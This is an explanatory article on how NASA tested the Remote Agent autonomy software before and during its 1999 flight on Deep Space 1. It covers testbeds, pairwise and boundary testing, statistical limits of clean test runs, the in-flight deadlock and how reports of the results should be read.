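# Verification and validation of onboard autonomy in spaceflight, from the Remote Agent experiment to later flight systems

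## What is onboard autonomy, and why is it hard to test?

Onboard autonomy is flight software that chooses a spacecraft's actions based on its current state and goals, without a human approving each one. Remote Agent was the first such software to control a NASA spacecraft, running the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. Planning software has since flown on Earth-observing satellites and on a Mars rover. Engineers must check that such software is fit to fly, and NASA (2021) estimated that planning and running this verification and validation takes about 80% of the total time on a typical project.

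An autonomous spacecraft receives goals and chooses the steps to reach them itself. This differs from automation, in which a spacecraft may run for days with nobody at the controls but takes every step from instructions that somebody wrote in advance.

### Timed commands and goals

Most spacecraft work from a list of instructions. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (2020) describes how observation satellites mostly run low-level, time-tagged instructions that ground staff generate and check before uploading. Suppose a probe has to photograph an asteroid to work out its own position. Its instructions might be to begin a twenty-minute turn towards the asteroid at 14:00, take the picture at 14:25, and turn back at 14:30. If the turn runs ten minutes late, the camera photographs the wrong patch of sky, because the probe takes the picture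 at 14:25 whether or not the turn has finished.

Deep Space 1 could take the same job as a goal, as *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes. The operators gave it only two goals, to spend an hour every day on orbit determination and to thrust with the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner, which turns goals into a schedule of activities, worked out that orbit determination required pictures of certain asteroids. It got the targets from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to point the camera. The executive, which carries out a plan by issuing commands and watching their results, then broke each activity down into single commands and checked that the camera stayed on throughout. Plans of this kind can contain ranges of permitted times instead of fixed ones, so the spacecraft can still take the picture if a turn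 finishes late.

The planner's search program contained nothing specific to Deep Space 1. Those details were in a domain model, the description of one spacecraft that a planner or diagnosis system reasons from. One entry specified that the ion engine may thrust only while the spacecraft holds a constant direction, and that thrusting draws 2,416 watts. Another prohibited taking pictures during thrusting. The next mission can reuse the general search program, or reasoning engine, unchanged, so its team has to write and validate only the model and the search hints that go with it. This saves work but moves much of the risk into the model. If the model is missing a rule, the planner can produce a plan that satisfies the model but harms the spacecraft.

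### Distance, contact and fast faults

According to NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, a radio command takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the positions of Earth and Mars in their orbits. A rover's message to Earth and the reply therefore take between 6 and 44 minutes in total, assuming an antenna is available. Perseverance's operators must reserve time on one of the large antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, and the antenna must be pointing at Mars when the rover wakes to receive its daily instructions.

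Some events end before controllers on Earth can respond. When the Curiosity rover landed in August 2012, the descent took seven minutes and the signal needed 14 to reach Earth, so the landing was over before controllers knew it had begun, as Palca (2012) reported. At other times there is no link at all. On November 21, 2026, the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo fired its thrusters to enter orbit around Mercury, and a software fault cut the burn short at about 77% of the planned change in velocity. Controllers learned what state the probe was in only after a scheduled loss of contact, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage*. According to *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), a spacecraft needs autonomy when it has to respond faster than the ground can receive its data, decide and send commands back. Pecheur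 (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, also lists cost as a motive, because teams of trained engineers who monitor a spacecraft from Earth are expensive.

BepiColombo was in safe mode when contact resumed. In safe mode, a spacecraft maintains only basic functions such as power, temperature control and communication while it waits for help from Earth. This is the standard last resort of fault management, which is the detection and diagnosis of failures on the spacecraft and the response to them. Safe mode protects the spacecraft but interrupts its normal work. Perseverance entered safe mode in November 2026 after both radios it uses to send large volumes of data to Mars orbiters malfunctioned, and NASA paused the rover's science (Rabie, 2026, *Perseverance Rover and Mars Odyssey Glitch Out at the Same Time*).

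When something fails, autonomy software can offer options between carrying on and stopping. If Remote Agent's executive switched the camera on and the sensors did not show that it was on, the diagnosis component compared the readings with its model, inferred which part had most likely failed and proposed a repair, such as a reset or a second attempt. If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and called the planner for a new plan that did not need the lost capability. Bernard and colleagues note that conventional missions have this kind of resilience only for a few critical hours, such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn, because engineers have to analyse and program each response by hand.

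### What testers have to show

Verification means showing that software meets its written specification, and validation means showing that it does what the mission needs in the conditions it will meet. Suppose a specification requires a rover to stop before any rock higher than 30 centimetres. A tester can verify that the rover does this, but checking it against the specification can't show whether 30 centimetres is the right limit on a slope of loose sand. That is a question for validation. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) observes that mathematical proof helps mainly with verification, and that engineers rely mostly on tests for validation.

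Engineers run the tests on testbeds, which are simulators or copies of flight hardware on the ground. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. Engineers first run the software with a simulated spacecraft on an ordinary computer. They then move it to the flight processor, connect real sensors and actuators, use robots or low-friction tables to reproduce the spacecraft's motion, and finally test it in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues argue that the software's outputs must feed back into the simulation at each stage. Traditional tests often play recorded data into the flight computer, which shows that the code runs and meets its timing requirements but not where a series of its choices would take the spacecraft.

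Remote Agent's developers argued that none of this was fundamentally new, because attitude control, which keeps a spacecraft pointing the right way, also issues commands based on the current state without an operator, and engineers trust it after testing. But they acknowledged in their report that autonomous software has a far larger range of behaviour, and that checking every situation would take an unmanageable number of tests. Both points are fair, but for planning a test campaign, the larger range matters more than the similarity to attitude control.

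### Too many situations, too many orderings, too few testbeds

Brat and Jonsson, in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, attribute the difficulty of testing autonomous software to the same adaptability that makes it useful. The software has to adapt to a large set of circumstances, some of them unknown to its designers, and testers have to account for the whole set. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, therefore abandoned testing all paths through the program, a method they associate with traditional flight software.

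Deep Space 1's diagnosis model covered twelve power switches, each with seven possible modes, including on, off, stuck on and stuck off. Together, the switches have 7<sup>12</sup> joint states, about 13.8 billion, and testing them all at one per second would take about 440 years. Most of those states combine many faults, and nobody would test them. If no more than two switches are faulty at a time, about 1.8 million states remain, which would take three weeks to test at the same rate. These counts exclude the switches' sensors, the thrusters, the goals that operators might send and the moment at which each fault occurs.

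It is also hard to put autonomous software into a chosen state for testing. Pecheur explains that operators of a conventional controller trigger each sequence from outside, and testers can connect their equipment to the same channel. An autonomous controller closes that loop on board, so testers can't rely on that channel. Judging the outcome is difficult too, because a set of goals may have many acceptable plans, whereas a timed list of commands has only one correct execution. Cardoso and colleagues point out that in space nobody can list all the decisions beforehand and specify the right answers.

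Autonomy software may behave differently when the same test is repeated, because it runs as several concurrent tasks that share one processor, and small differences in timing change the order of their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Nearly all of these orderings may be harmless, but some can cause deadlock, in which each task waits forever for the other. For example, one task might take control of the camera and then need the pointing system, while another takes the pointing system and then needs the camera. Both succeed if one finishes before the other starts, but they deadlock if each takes its first item before the other is done. The inputs are identical in both cases, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Remote Agent deadlocked in flight because of an ordering that had never occurred in a year of testing. Model checking addresses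 this problem by automatically exploring every reachable state of a simplified model of the software.

Timing also depends on the machine. Workstations and flight processors run at different speeds, and real sensors and actuators have their own delays, so some orderings of events may appear only on hardware close to the spacecraft's own. Such hardware is always scarce. Remote Agent's team could run simulations on as many workstations as it wanted, at up to 35 times real time. But the whole Deep Space 1 project had only one of each of the testbeds most like the spacecraft, and these could not run faster than real time. The team completed ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

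Testbeds rely on assumptions about how wheels, valves and motors behave, so spending more money on them would not fully solve the problem. Brat and Jonsson remark that a better testbed only postpones the problem, since someone must then validate it, and that even field trials on Earth only approximate Mars. Hobbs and colleagues call the resulting stalemate a "trust gap", in which project managers will not trust software that has had too little testing, but also will not give generous test time to software they do not trust.

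### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose a team overcomes all this and completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. Let *p* be the true probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since a higher failure rate would make *n* straight successes even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, the left side is close to −*np*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety analysts apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

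For 3,000 clean runs the bound is 0.1%. The mission risk this implies depends on how much operation each run represents. If each run covers two days, a two-year mission contains 365 such periods, and a failure rate of 0.1% in each gives a 31% chance of at least one failure. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a failure means a day in safe mode or the loss of the spacecraft. At ten tests every four weeks, 3,000 runs would take 23 years. A month on the scarce testbed could yield ten clean runs, which would exclude only failure rates above about 26%.

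For software on which lives depend, the test times become impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this target would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would only shorten the wait to 114 years. They found one exception, for programs that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. A planner that produces one plan every few days meets the first condition, but Remote Agent's planner did not meet the second, because it needed 50 to 90 minutes for each plan on the flight processor.

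The bound also applies to only one version of the software. Repairing a fault after a failed test produces a different program, so strictly the count starts again from zero. Some statistical models extrapolate from the history of repairs, but when Butler and Finelli applied one to a program from an earlier experiment, they calculated that the last bug that had to be removed to reach their target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

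All of these calculations assume that testers draw each case with the same probability that it has in real operation, a condition that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes explicit. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile, and spacecraft teams can seldom match it in testing. Test teams usually pick situations that look dangerous instead, with good reason. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) examines the same practice among makers of self-driving cars and finds that even complete coverage of a chosen set of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown. Testing hard cases may not even remove the bugs that matter. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were of a kind that causes a failure once in 5,000 years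 of use, so repairing one would hardly change the failure rate.

Car makers can record how people drive, but the team behind a probe bound for an unvisited asteroid has to guess the operational profile from models of the spacecraft and its surroundings. If a valve closes faster in the simulator than on the real spacecraft, all 3,000 runs share the error, and the 0.1% figure applies only to the simulator.

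## How was Remote Agent tested before it flew?

NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory spent two years preparing Remote Agent for its flight in May 1999. They first intended it to be part of Deep Space 1's main flight software. In March 1997 the project switched to software from the Mars Pathfinder lander and made Remote Agent an experiment lasting at most six days. Testing had to find faults in a new kind of program and convince the spacecraft's team, which had an asteroid encounter coming up in July 1999.

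### The parts and their messages

Remote Agent had three main parts: the planner, the executive and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. A smaller component, the mission manager, stored the operators' goals. When the executive needed a plan, it sent the mission manager a start time and the spacecraft's predicted state at that time. The mission manager added the goals for the next stretch of the mission and passed everything to the planner. The navigation software supplied the planner with asteroid targets and a thrusting schedule, and the attitude control software calculated how long each turn would take.

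The planner then sent the executive a set of parallel timelines, such as one for the camera and one for the spacecraft's pointing direction. According to Bernard and colleagues, a plan contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out and 90 to 134 constraints. A constraint might require "take navigation images" on the camera timeline to occur during a period on the pointing timeline when the camera was aimed at the right asteroid.

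Livingstone received a copy of every command that the executive sent to the ordinary flight software, along with sensor readings that other programs had reduced to coarse values such as high, low or nominal. It reported the state of each component to the executive and, on request, recommended a repair one action at a time. All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software went through a small program called the RAX (Remote Agent Experiment) manager.

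Each of Remote Agent's three parts had its own reasoning engine and its own description of Deep Space 1. The planner had constraints, Livingstone had models of components such as switches and thruster valves, and the executive had procedures. For example, the executive had two ways to reach a given thrust level, depending on whether the ion engine was in standby or already thrusting. A separate team looked after each reasoning engine and described the whole spacecraft for it, so an engineer had to talk to three people to find out how Remote Agent handled the camera. Bernard and colleagues report that the hardest modelling errors came from interactions between different parts of a model, whose builders might have made conflicting assumptions without writing them down.

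The team focused its formal tests on these descriptions and relied on the same tests to exercise the engines, reasoning that an engine that had run unchanged for years with many different models was probably sound. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues still considered this reasonable, but only for old code. The deadlock in flight came from the executive's plan-running code, which the team had tested only indirectly.

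### Testing around the planned flight

In what it called baseline testing, the team tested the two scenarios it expected to fly and then variations on them. In the 12-hour scenario, the executive would carry out a plan made on the ground, photograph asteroids and deal with a simulated sensor failure. In the six-day scenario, Remote Agent would make its own plans, run the ion engine and respond to more serious simulated faults. One of these was a camera switch stuck on, which would require a new plan that left the camera on.

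Testers varied the goals, the timing and severity of the faults, and the flight software's responses to commands. Without an efficient tool for building new scenarios, they had to run a baseline scenario up to the point where the variation began. The spacecraft's first turn came about six hours into the scenario, so each test of a thruster failure during a turn took at least six hours.

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) explains that this method gives high confidence near the baseline but very low confidence for other sets of goals. It suits a mission whose plans change slowly and are final well before flight, but Remote Agent's plans changed in March 1999, two months before flight. The project decided that Remote Agent should not switch the camera off, because of concerns about thermal effects, and limited thrusting to about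 12 hours instead of four days. The team, which had by then finished its formal planner tests, responded by compressing the six-day scenario into two days.

### From workstations to flight hardware

The team used six kinds of testbed, which became available one after another as the flight approached.

| Testbed | Processor and surroundings | Number | Speed relative to real time | Ready | Formal tests |
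|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | Office computer with the team's own simulator | Unlimited | 35 times | August 1997 | 269 planner tests on each of six releases |
| Babybed | PowerPC processor with the team's own simulator | 2 | 7 times | February 1998 | More than 300 on each of six releases |
| Radbed | Flight processor with the team's own simulator | 1 | 1 | April 1998 | Part of the Babybed programme |
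| Papabed | Flight processor with Deep Space 1's official simulators | 1 | 1 | November 1998 | 10 on one release |
| Hotbench | Flight processor with spare flight hardware and official simulators | 1 | 1 | March 1999 | 10 on each of two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight processor with spare flight hardware and official simulators | 1 | 1 | April 1999 | 2 on the final release |

Remote Agent exchanged the same kinds of messages with the flight software on every testbed and could receive the same range of replies, though the replies were more realistic on the expensive testbeds. The team therefore expected most results from the cheap testbeds to hold on the expensive ones. This assumption was safest for the planner, which took a set of inputs and produced a plan with almost no reliance on real-time services. The team's simulator could also skip idle periods, so a run of the six-day scenario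 could take less than an hour.

Tests on the Babybed and Radbed testbeds covered a wide range of faults. They included 54 tests of the planner, 110 in which Livingstone had to diagnose the most likely failures, and 20 scenarios that exercised all the parts together. A tool set up each scenario, monitored the data coming back, stopped the run and saved the logs. The whole set took only about a week because the tool could run tests unattended overnight. Engineers still had to analyse the results themselves.

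On the Papabed, the team ran the off-nominal scenarios, in which something goes wrong, that were most likely or could do the most damage. These tests revealed no bugs. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) think this was because the team had already tested these responses thoroughly on the Babybeds. They add that developers had found most problems on the realistic testbeds while integrating the software, before formal testing began. The team reserved the Hotbench and the DS1 Testbed for the planned scenarios and a few safety requirements.

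The machines with the team's own simulator completed more than 3,400 formal runs, and the other three testbeds completed 32. The simulator runs do not give a failure rate, because they cover six versions of the software and the testers chose the cases deliberately.

Errors in the executive's procedures tended to appear each time the team moved to a more realistic testbed. Some functions that Remote Agent's programming language, Lisp, needed were missing from the flight operating system or behaved differently there. The team reached the Papabed, the first testbed on which Remote Agent worked with the actual flight software, only six months before the flight. Getting Remote Agent to produce and carry out a plan there took more than another month.

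### Choosing the planner's tests

A planner can fail by producing a plan that breaks a rule, or no plan within the time allowed, which for Remote Agent was typically one to four hours. Smith and colleagues described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the health of the camera, the number of asteroid targets and the length of a turn. A test engineer chose two to ten values for each, mostly by intuition.

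Even these few values allow about 30 billion combinations, although some could never occur in flight. The team reduced them to 126 cases by requiring only that every feasible pair of values appear in at least one case. Such a set will expose any bug that depends on one or two of the chosen values. But failures were hard to explain because each case differed from the baseline in several ways, so the team added 119 cases that each changed a single value in a baseline that already worked. Another 22 cases tested the planner's interfaces. The total of 267 is close to the 269 that Bernard and colleagues report, but Smith and colleagues report 289.

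People's time limited the planner team's testing more than computer time did. A full test cycle took 5.6 work-weeks, but running the cases and the automatic checks took only about half a day. The team spent about three weeks updating and debugging the test cases and tools, because the planner's inputs changed with every release, and another week and a half working out why cases had failed.

### Checking plans automatically

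*Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* describes a program Feather and Smith built to check each plan against the planner's constraints. The program loaded the plan into a database, and a translator converted more than 200 constraints into database queries. When the planner team changed the constraints, the translator could generate the queries again. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

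One constraint required every idle period of the ion engine to lie directly between two periods of thrusting. The translator split this into two conditions so that an error report would be more precise. The condition for the end of the idle period was:

∀*x* [Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ end(*x*) = start(*y*))]

In words, every idle period *x* must have a thrusting period *y* that starts exactly when *x* ends. The other condition requires a thrusting period that ends exactly when *x* starts. The checker is simpler than the planner because it only has to compare times in a finished plan, whereas the planner has to search for times that fit. Feather and Smith also inserted deliberate errors into good plans to make sure the checker caught them.

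A plan with no idle periods would also meet this constraint, but it would not test whether the planner handles them correctly. The checker therefore reported such cases separately and listed the constraints that each plan had exercised. It also compared each activity with the planner's recorded reasons for including it, which could reveal a plan that was right by accident.

These checks showed only that the planner followed its domain model, so they could not reveal a rule missing from the model. Smith and colleagues therefore wrote a second, smaller set of requirements in formal logic and gave spacecraft engineers an English version to review. This provided a partly independent check, but they acknowledged that the requirements could still be incomplete or the English version might not match the logic.

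### What the tests found and missed

Between April 1997 and April 1999, the team filed 580 problem reports, mostly bugs but also some requests and reminders.

| Subject | Problem reports |
|---|---|
| Planner | 233 |
| Executive | 100 |
| Livingstone | 85 |
| System as a whole | 77 |
| Simulator | 30 |
| RAX manager | 22 |
| Communication | 22 |
| Other | 11 |

Nayak and colleagues mention more than 800 bugs in six months, but note that developers often fixed bugs without filing a report. About 45% of the bug reports about the planner concerned its domain model, and fewer than 10% its reasoning engine. Livingstone was the most stable part of Remote Agent, because its technology was more mature and its task hardly changed during the project.

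Smith and colleagues also sorted 193 planner bugs by how they were found. Test cases that changed one value at a time found 104, pairwise cases found another 25, and interface tests and chance discoveries during development accounted for the other 64. Together, the single-value and pairwise cases found 88% of the bugs that led to a wrong plan or to no plan in time, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the engine. These percentages include only known bugs, so they don't measure how many were left.

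One of the bugs found by chance depended on three values together: the time the ion engine took to start, the time left until the next period for navigation pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. Pairwise tests can miss such a bug. In a simplified example, suppose the planner fails only if the engine starts slowly, the picture period is close and the turn is long. Four tests can cover every pair of values if one has none of these conditions and each of the others has a different two. The planner passes all four because no test combines all three conditions.

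The real values were continuous, and Nayak and colleagues note that an equation could have described the dangerous combinations exactly. But the test generator did not use the structure of the domain model, so it could not find them. Smith and colleagues suggest adding a few larger combinations to the pairwise set. They would choose these by analysing the model, because they doubt a tester's intuition would find them.

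Most of the planner problems that appeared in the last four months involved running out of time. The planner built a plan through a series of choices, and when it reached a dead end, it undid the latest choice and tried another. If the mistake was much earlier, the planner could try every combination of the later choices before returning to it, and 20 two-way choices have about a million combinations. In the six-day scenario, the gaps between activities were usually long enough for the planner to fit everything in without undoing choices. The two-day scenario removed those gaps. Smith and colleagues state that the two-day scenario exposed no new bugs, but elsewhere in the same paper they attribute new time-limit failures to it, as do Nayak and colleagues.

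The testers had also assumed that turns would last at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. No pairwise method could have corrected this, because the test values did not include the longer turns.

### Why the team refused to fix some bugs

From January 1999, bug fixes needed the approval of a change control board made up of senior team members. The board reviewed each proposed change, including the exact lines of code, and voted on it. It received 66 requests, 22 of them for the planner, and refused 18. It became stricter as the flight approached, refusing six of the last ten.

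Leaving a known bug in place can be safer than repairing it, because the repair may introduce an unknown one. To rule that out, the team would have had to repeat its tests on the changed software. The planner's test cycle alone took more than five work-weeks, and ten tests on the Hotbench took four weeks. If engineers understand what triggers a known bug, they can often prevent the trigger from occurring in flight. The board often chose to fly thoroughly tested software with restrictions on its goals and other inputs, rather than repaired software with little evidence that it worked as a whole.

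Operators can avoid a troublesome set of goals, but they cannot choose when a component will fail. A serious fault would make the executive request a new plan from whatever point the spacecraft had reached in its schedule, and the planner might run out of time when starting from some of those points.

### How 88 cases stood in for 172,800

It was too late to revise the whole planner test suite for the two-day scenario, so the team concentrated on when the planner might have to start again. It designed the scenario to avoid the harmful combinations of constraints at any such time, and then tested whether it had succeeded. The team counted each of the 172,800 seconds in the two days as a possible start time.

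Most of these start times lead to similar plans. If a fault occurs shortly before a period for navigation pictures, the new plan has to include the turns and pictures for that period, but if it occurs after the period has ended, the plan can leave them out. The structure of the plan therefore changes at the end of the period. Between two such changes, the activities and their arrangement stay the same and only their times shift, so a single test can represent thousands of start times.

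Engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 boundaries by hand. They created 88 test cases with start times at, near or between these boundaries, and the tests uncovered two new bugs. From the results, the team calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. The team prepared contingency procedures in case a fault occurred in those minutes. A failure to plan would not by itself have endangered the spacecraft, because the executive could keep it in standby indefinitely.

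Random testing would have needed far more cases to support such a low figure. Success at 88 randomly chosen start times would have excluded only failure rates above about 3.3%. The stronger result applies only to this scenario, and it depends on the engineers having found every boundary, since a missed one could hide start times that behaved differently from those tested. Still, this was the best-designed part of the planner's test programme, because the team chose its cases from the structure of the model. Bernard and colleagues thought that software could eventually apply the method automatically throughout development.

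### The single-command cut-off

The team also made sure the spacecraft would be safe if Remote Agent failed despite the testing. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's conventional fault protection, could shut Remote Agent down. The RAX manager would block all messages between Remote Agent and the flight software, then stop the program. The manager was part of the flight software that Deep Space 1 carried at launch, and like the rest of that software it did not depend on Lisp.

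The engineers set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly earlier than the conventional fault protection, so that it could try to solve a problem first. If Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault.

With this cut-off in place, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by issuing a harmful command before anything stopped it. The team tested the first danger by making Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up these resources. To guard against the second, subsystem engineers reviewed the commands from the planned scenarios, and software checked them against the flight rules. These checks gave weaker protection, because a fault could lead to commands that nobody had reviewed, and a shutdown could not reverse a command the spacecraft had already carried out.

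The operations team rehearsed the experiment twice, using the Hotbench in place of the spacecraft. The first rehearsal covered the start-up procedure and the opening hours of the 12-hour scenario, and the second covered the entire two-day scenario. According to Nayak and colleagues, the RAX manager's tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

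## What did the 1999 flight show?

Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for about 35 hours in May 1999, in two runs. The first ended after 29 hours because the executive had deadlocked. The second lasted six hours and met the objectives the first had missed. Each run also contained an unplanned fault, and Remote Agent's own diagnosis resolved neither.

### A week instead of three

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting May 10, which left time to repeat it if something went wrong. On May 6 the spacecraft went into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter in July. That left Remote Agent with the week of May 17, and the project agreed to skip the 12-hour scenario and start with the two-day one.

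The project skipped the 12-hour scenario, so the spacecraft depended on its own planner from the first hour. Nayak and colleagues see this decision as strong evidence that the project had come to trust the software. Lack of time was also a reason for skipping the scenario.

### The first run

Deep Space 1 was 120 million kilometres from Earth, and radio signals took 13 minutes to make the round trip (Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on May 17, data from the spacecraft confirmed that the two-day scenario had started.

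As the planner made its first plan in flight, a display on the ground plotted its progress against the number of steps it had tried. The plot is a straight diagonal if the planner never has to undo a choice. The line strayed from the diagonal much more than it had in a test on the Papabed testbed the day before, so the planner was undoing many more choices, and the team worried that it might run out of time.

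The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the Papabed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues count this as proof that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals, though they admit that their own discomfort was much like that of autonomy's critics. The planner passed a test that nobody had rehearsed, but the mismatch also meant that the final rehearsal had used the wrong inputs.

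The first simulated fault came on Monday, when the camera appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use, pointed the spacecraft at each asteroid target and took the pictures. It then turned the spacecraft to the thrust direction and started the ion engine.

### Finding the deadlock

By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday it was clear that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop thrusting. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the rest of Remote Agent was still running and the spacecraft was healthy. According to Rayman, the team avoided anything that might spoil the evidence. The executive could still accept individual commands, so the engineers sent it some to learn more about its state before shutting it down.

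A ground command halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to a JPL statement that SpaceDaily reprinted as *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it switched the engine on, shut the engine down.

By then the team had nearly finished its diagnosis. Remote Agent sent a short message to Earth for every significant event, including messages between its own parts. The engineers could tell at once from these reports that it had neither abandoned the plan nor merely failed to send one command. By late Tuesday afternoon they had traced the problem to a deadlock between two tasks in the code that ran the plan.

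Engineers worked out the cause of the bug using data from Remote Agent, but some accounts give the software too much credit. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes a developer as saying that Remote Agent provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. However, Livingstone's models covered the spacecraft's hardware, not the executive's code. The project also never sent the repair to the spacecraft, although *Very Remote Debugging* repeats a popular story that the team fixed the running code in space.

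The failure surprised the people who had built the executive. Ron Garret, who developed its programming language, told Bell in *LISP in Space* that a formal proof and extensive ground tests had made the team very confident. JPL reported about 3,000 ground runs without the bug. If the flight had been just one more such run, the chance of a deadlock would have been below about 0.1%. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues suggest in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the operating environment in flight changed the order in which the tasks took their turns, which is a likelier explanation than bad luck.

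### Why the project refused the patch

The engineers quickly wrote a patch. They also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, and tested both on the Papabed overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough.

The patch was riskier than the scenario, though both were equally new. The scenario mostly gave the existing program new goals, which the planner was designed to handle. The patch changed the code that ran every plan, so an error in it could have affected anything Remote Agent did. The team's change control board had refused repairs before the flight for the same reason.

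The project still had to accept that the deadlock might recur, which it judged very unlikely based on experience with the ground testbeds. A rough calculation shows how much that judgement depended on the ground tests. If deadlocks occur at random at a constant rate, one deadlock in about 20 hours of flight implies about a 26% chance of another in the next six hours (1 − e<sup>−6/20</sup>). Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system testing without the error, and including those hours lowers the chance to about 2%. The lower figure holds only if timing on the spacecraft resembled timing on the ground, which the first run had just put in doubt.

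There were better reasons to go ahead. The spacecraft had stayed safe for hours while the executive was deadlocked, and the team now knew what the failure looked like. The team had also tested a contingency procedure that would achieve most of the remaining objectives even if the deadlock came back.

### The second run and the simulated faults

The six-hour scenario ran on Friday, May 21, with three more simulated faults. The whole flight therefore included four.

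| Simulated fault | Date | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | May 17 | Tried several times to switch the camera off, then made a new plan that left it on |
| Electronics unit not communicating over the data bus | May 21 | Reset the unit |
| Failed sensor | May 21 | Identified the sensor as faulty, instead of the device it measured |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | May 21 | Switched to a way of controlling the spacecraft's orientation that did not need that thruster |

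Of the four faults, only the camera fault forced a new plan. Remote Agent could handle the other three and continue with its existing plan.

Livingstone could recognise the failed sensor because its model allowed for faults in sensors as well as in the equipment they measured. For example, if a switch's position sensor reads "off" while a separate current sensor shows that the device is still drawing power, one broken position sensor explains both readings. If the switch really were off, the current sensor would have to be wrong.

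The thruster fault was harder to diagnose because no sensor measured the valve directly. Livingstone inferred from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves had stuck, but it could not determine which. The same change of control mode would work in either case, so the distinction did not matter.

### The lost message

The second run went well until it was time to start the ion engine. Remote Agent sent one of the preparatory commands, and the engine responded correctly. But the reading that should have confirmed this was lost somewhere between the main flight software and the RAX manager. Livingstone never received it, so its estimate of the engine's state no longer matched the actual state.

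Without the confirmation, the executive stopped the start-up sequence and continued with the rest of the plan. The engine therefore did not thrust on Friday, but the mistaken estimate caused no other harm. According to Rayman, this thrusting was the only planned activity that Remote Agent missed.

Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost. They had known before the flight that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. If the flight software had repeated its readings at intervals, a later message could have corrected the estimate, but the team had considered that outside the scope of the experiment. Stopping was a safe response to missing information, but it left a working engine unused, and the same error could have had worse consequences in a plan that relied more heavily on the engine's state.

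### What "100% of objectives" means

Bernard and colleagues, Nayak and colleagues, and JPL all report that the flight achieved 100% of its validation objectives. Nayak and colleagues list 13 objectives: five for the planner, five for the executive and three for Livingstone. For example, the planner had to make plans on board and replan after a failure, the executive had to recognise when a plan had failed, and Livingstone had to confirm that commands had taken effect.

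Each of these describes something Remote Agent should be able to do, and one success could be enough to meet it. None sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum time without a failure. A run that ended in deadlock could therefore still count for 70%, and Friday's missed thrusting did not matter because Remote Agent had already started the engine during Monday's run.

One of the 13 is hard to match to the flight. The executive was supposed to carry out plans made on the ground as well as on board. The 12-hour scenario was designed to show this but never flew, and neither team report describes a ground-made plan in its account of the two runs.

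The simulated faults were also an easier test than real ones. Engineers fed Remote Agent false sensor readings while the hardware kept working. This tested whether the software could choose a suitable response to a set of symptoms, with the real flight processor and real delays, but could not show that the response would have fixed a real fault. For the camera, the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* explains that Remote Agent's models included the switch commands but that the commands were never issued.

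The same team also wrote the models and chose the faults, and it modelled only the equipment and failures the experiment needed. The symptoms were therefore ones Livingstone had been built to recognise. A real failure might produce readings that no modeller had anticipated. Livingstone had an "unknown" mode for such cases, which allowed it to diagnose a component as failed without identifying how it had failed, but none of the four planned faults called for this mode.

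The unplanned events are more informative, although there were only three. The planner handled the unexpected asteroid file. The executive could not recover from the deadlock, and Livingstone did not correct its estimate after the lost message. Both failures were in software or in the links between programs, which the simulated hardware faults hardly tested.

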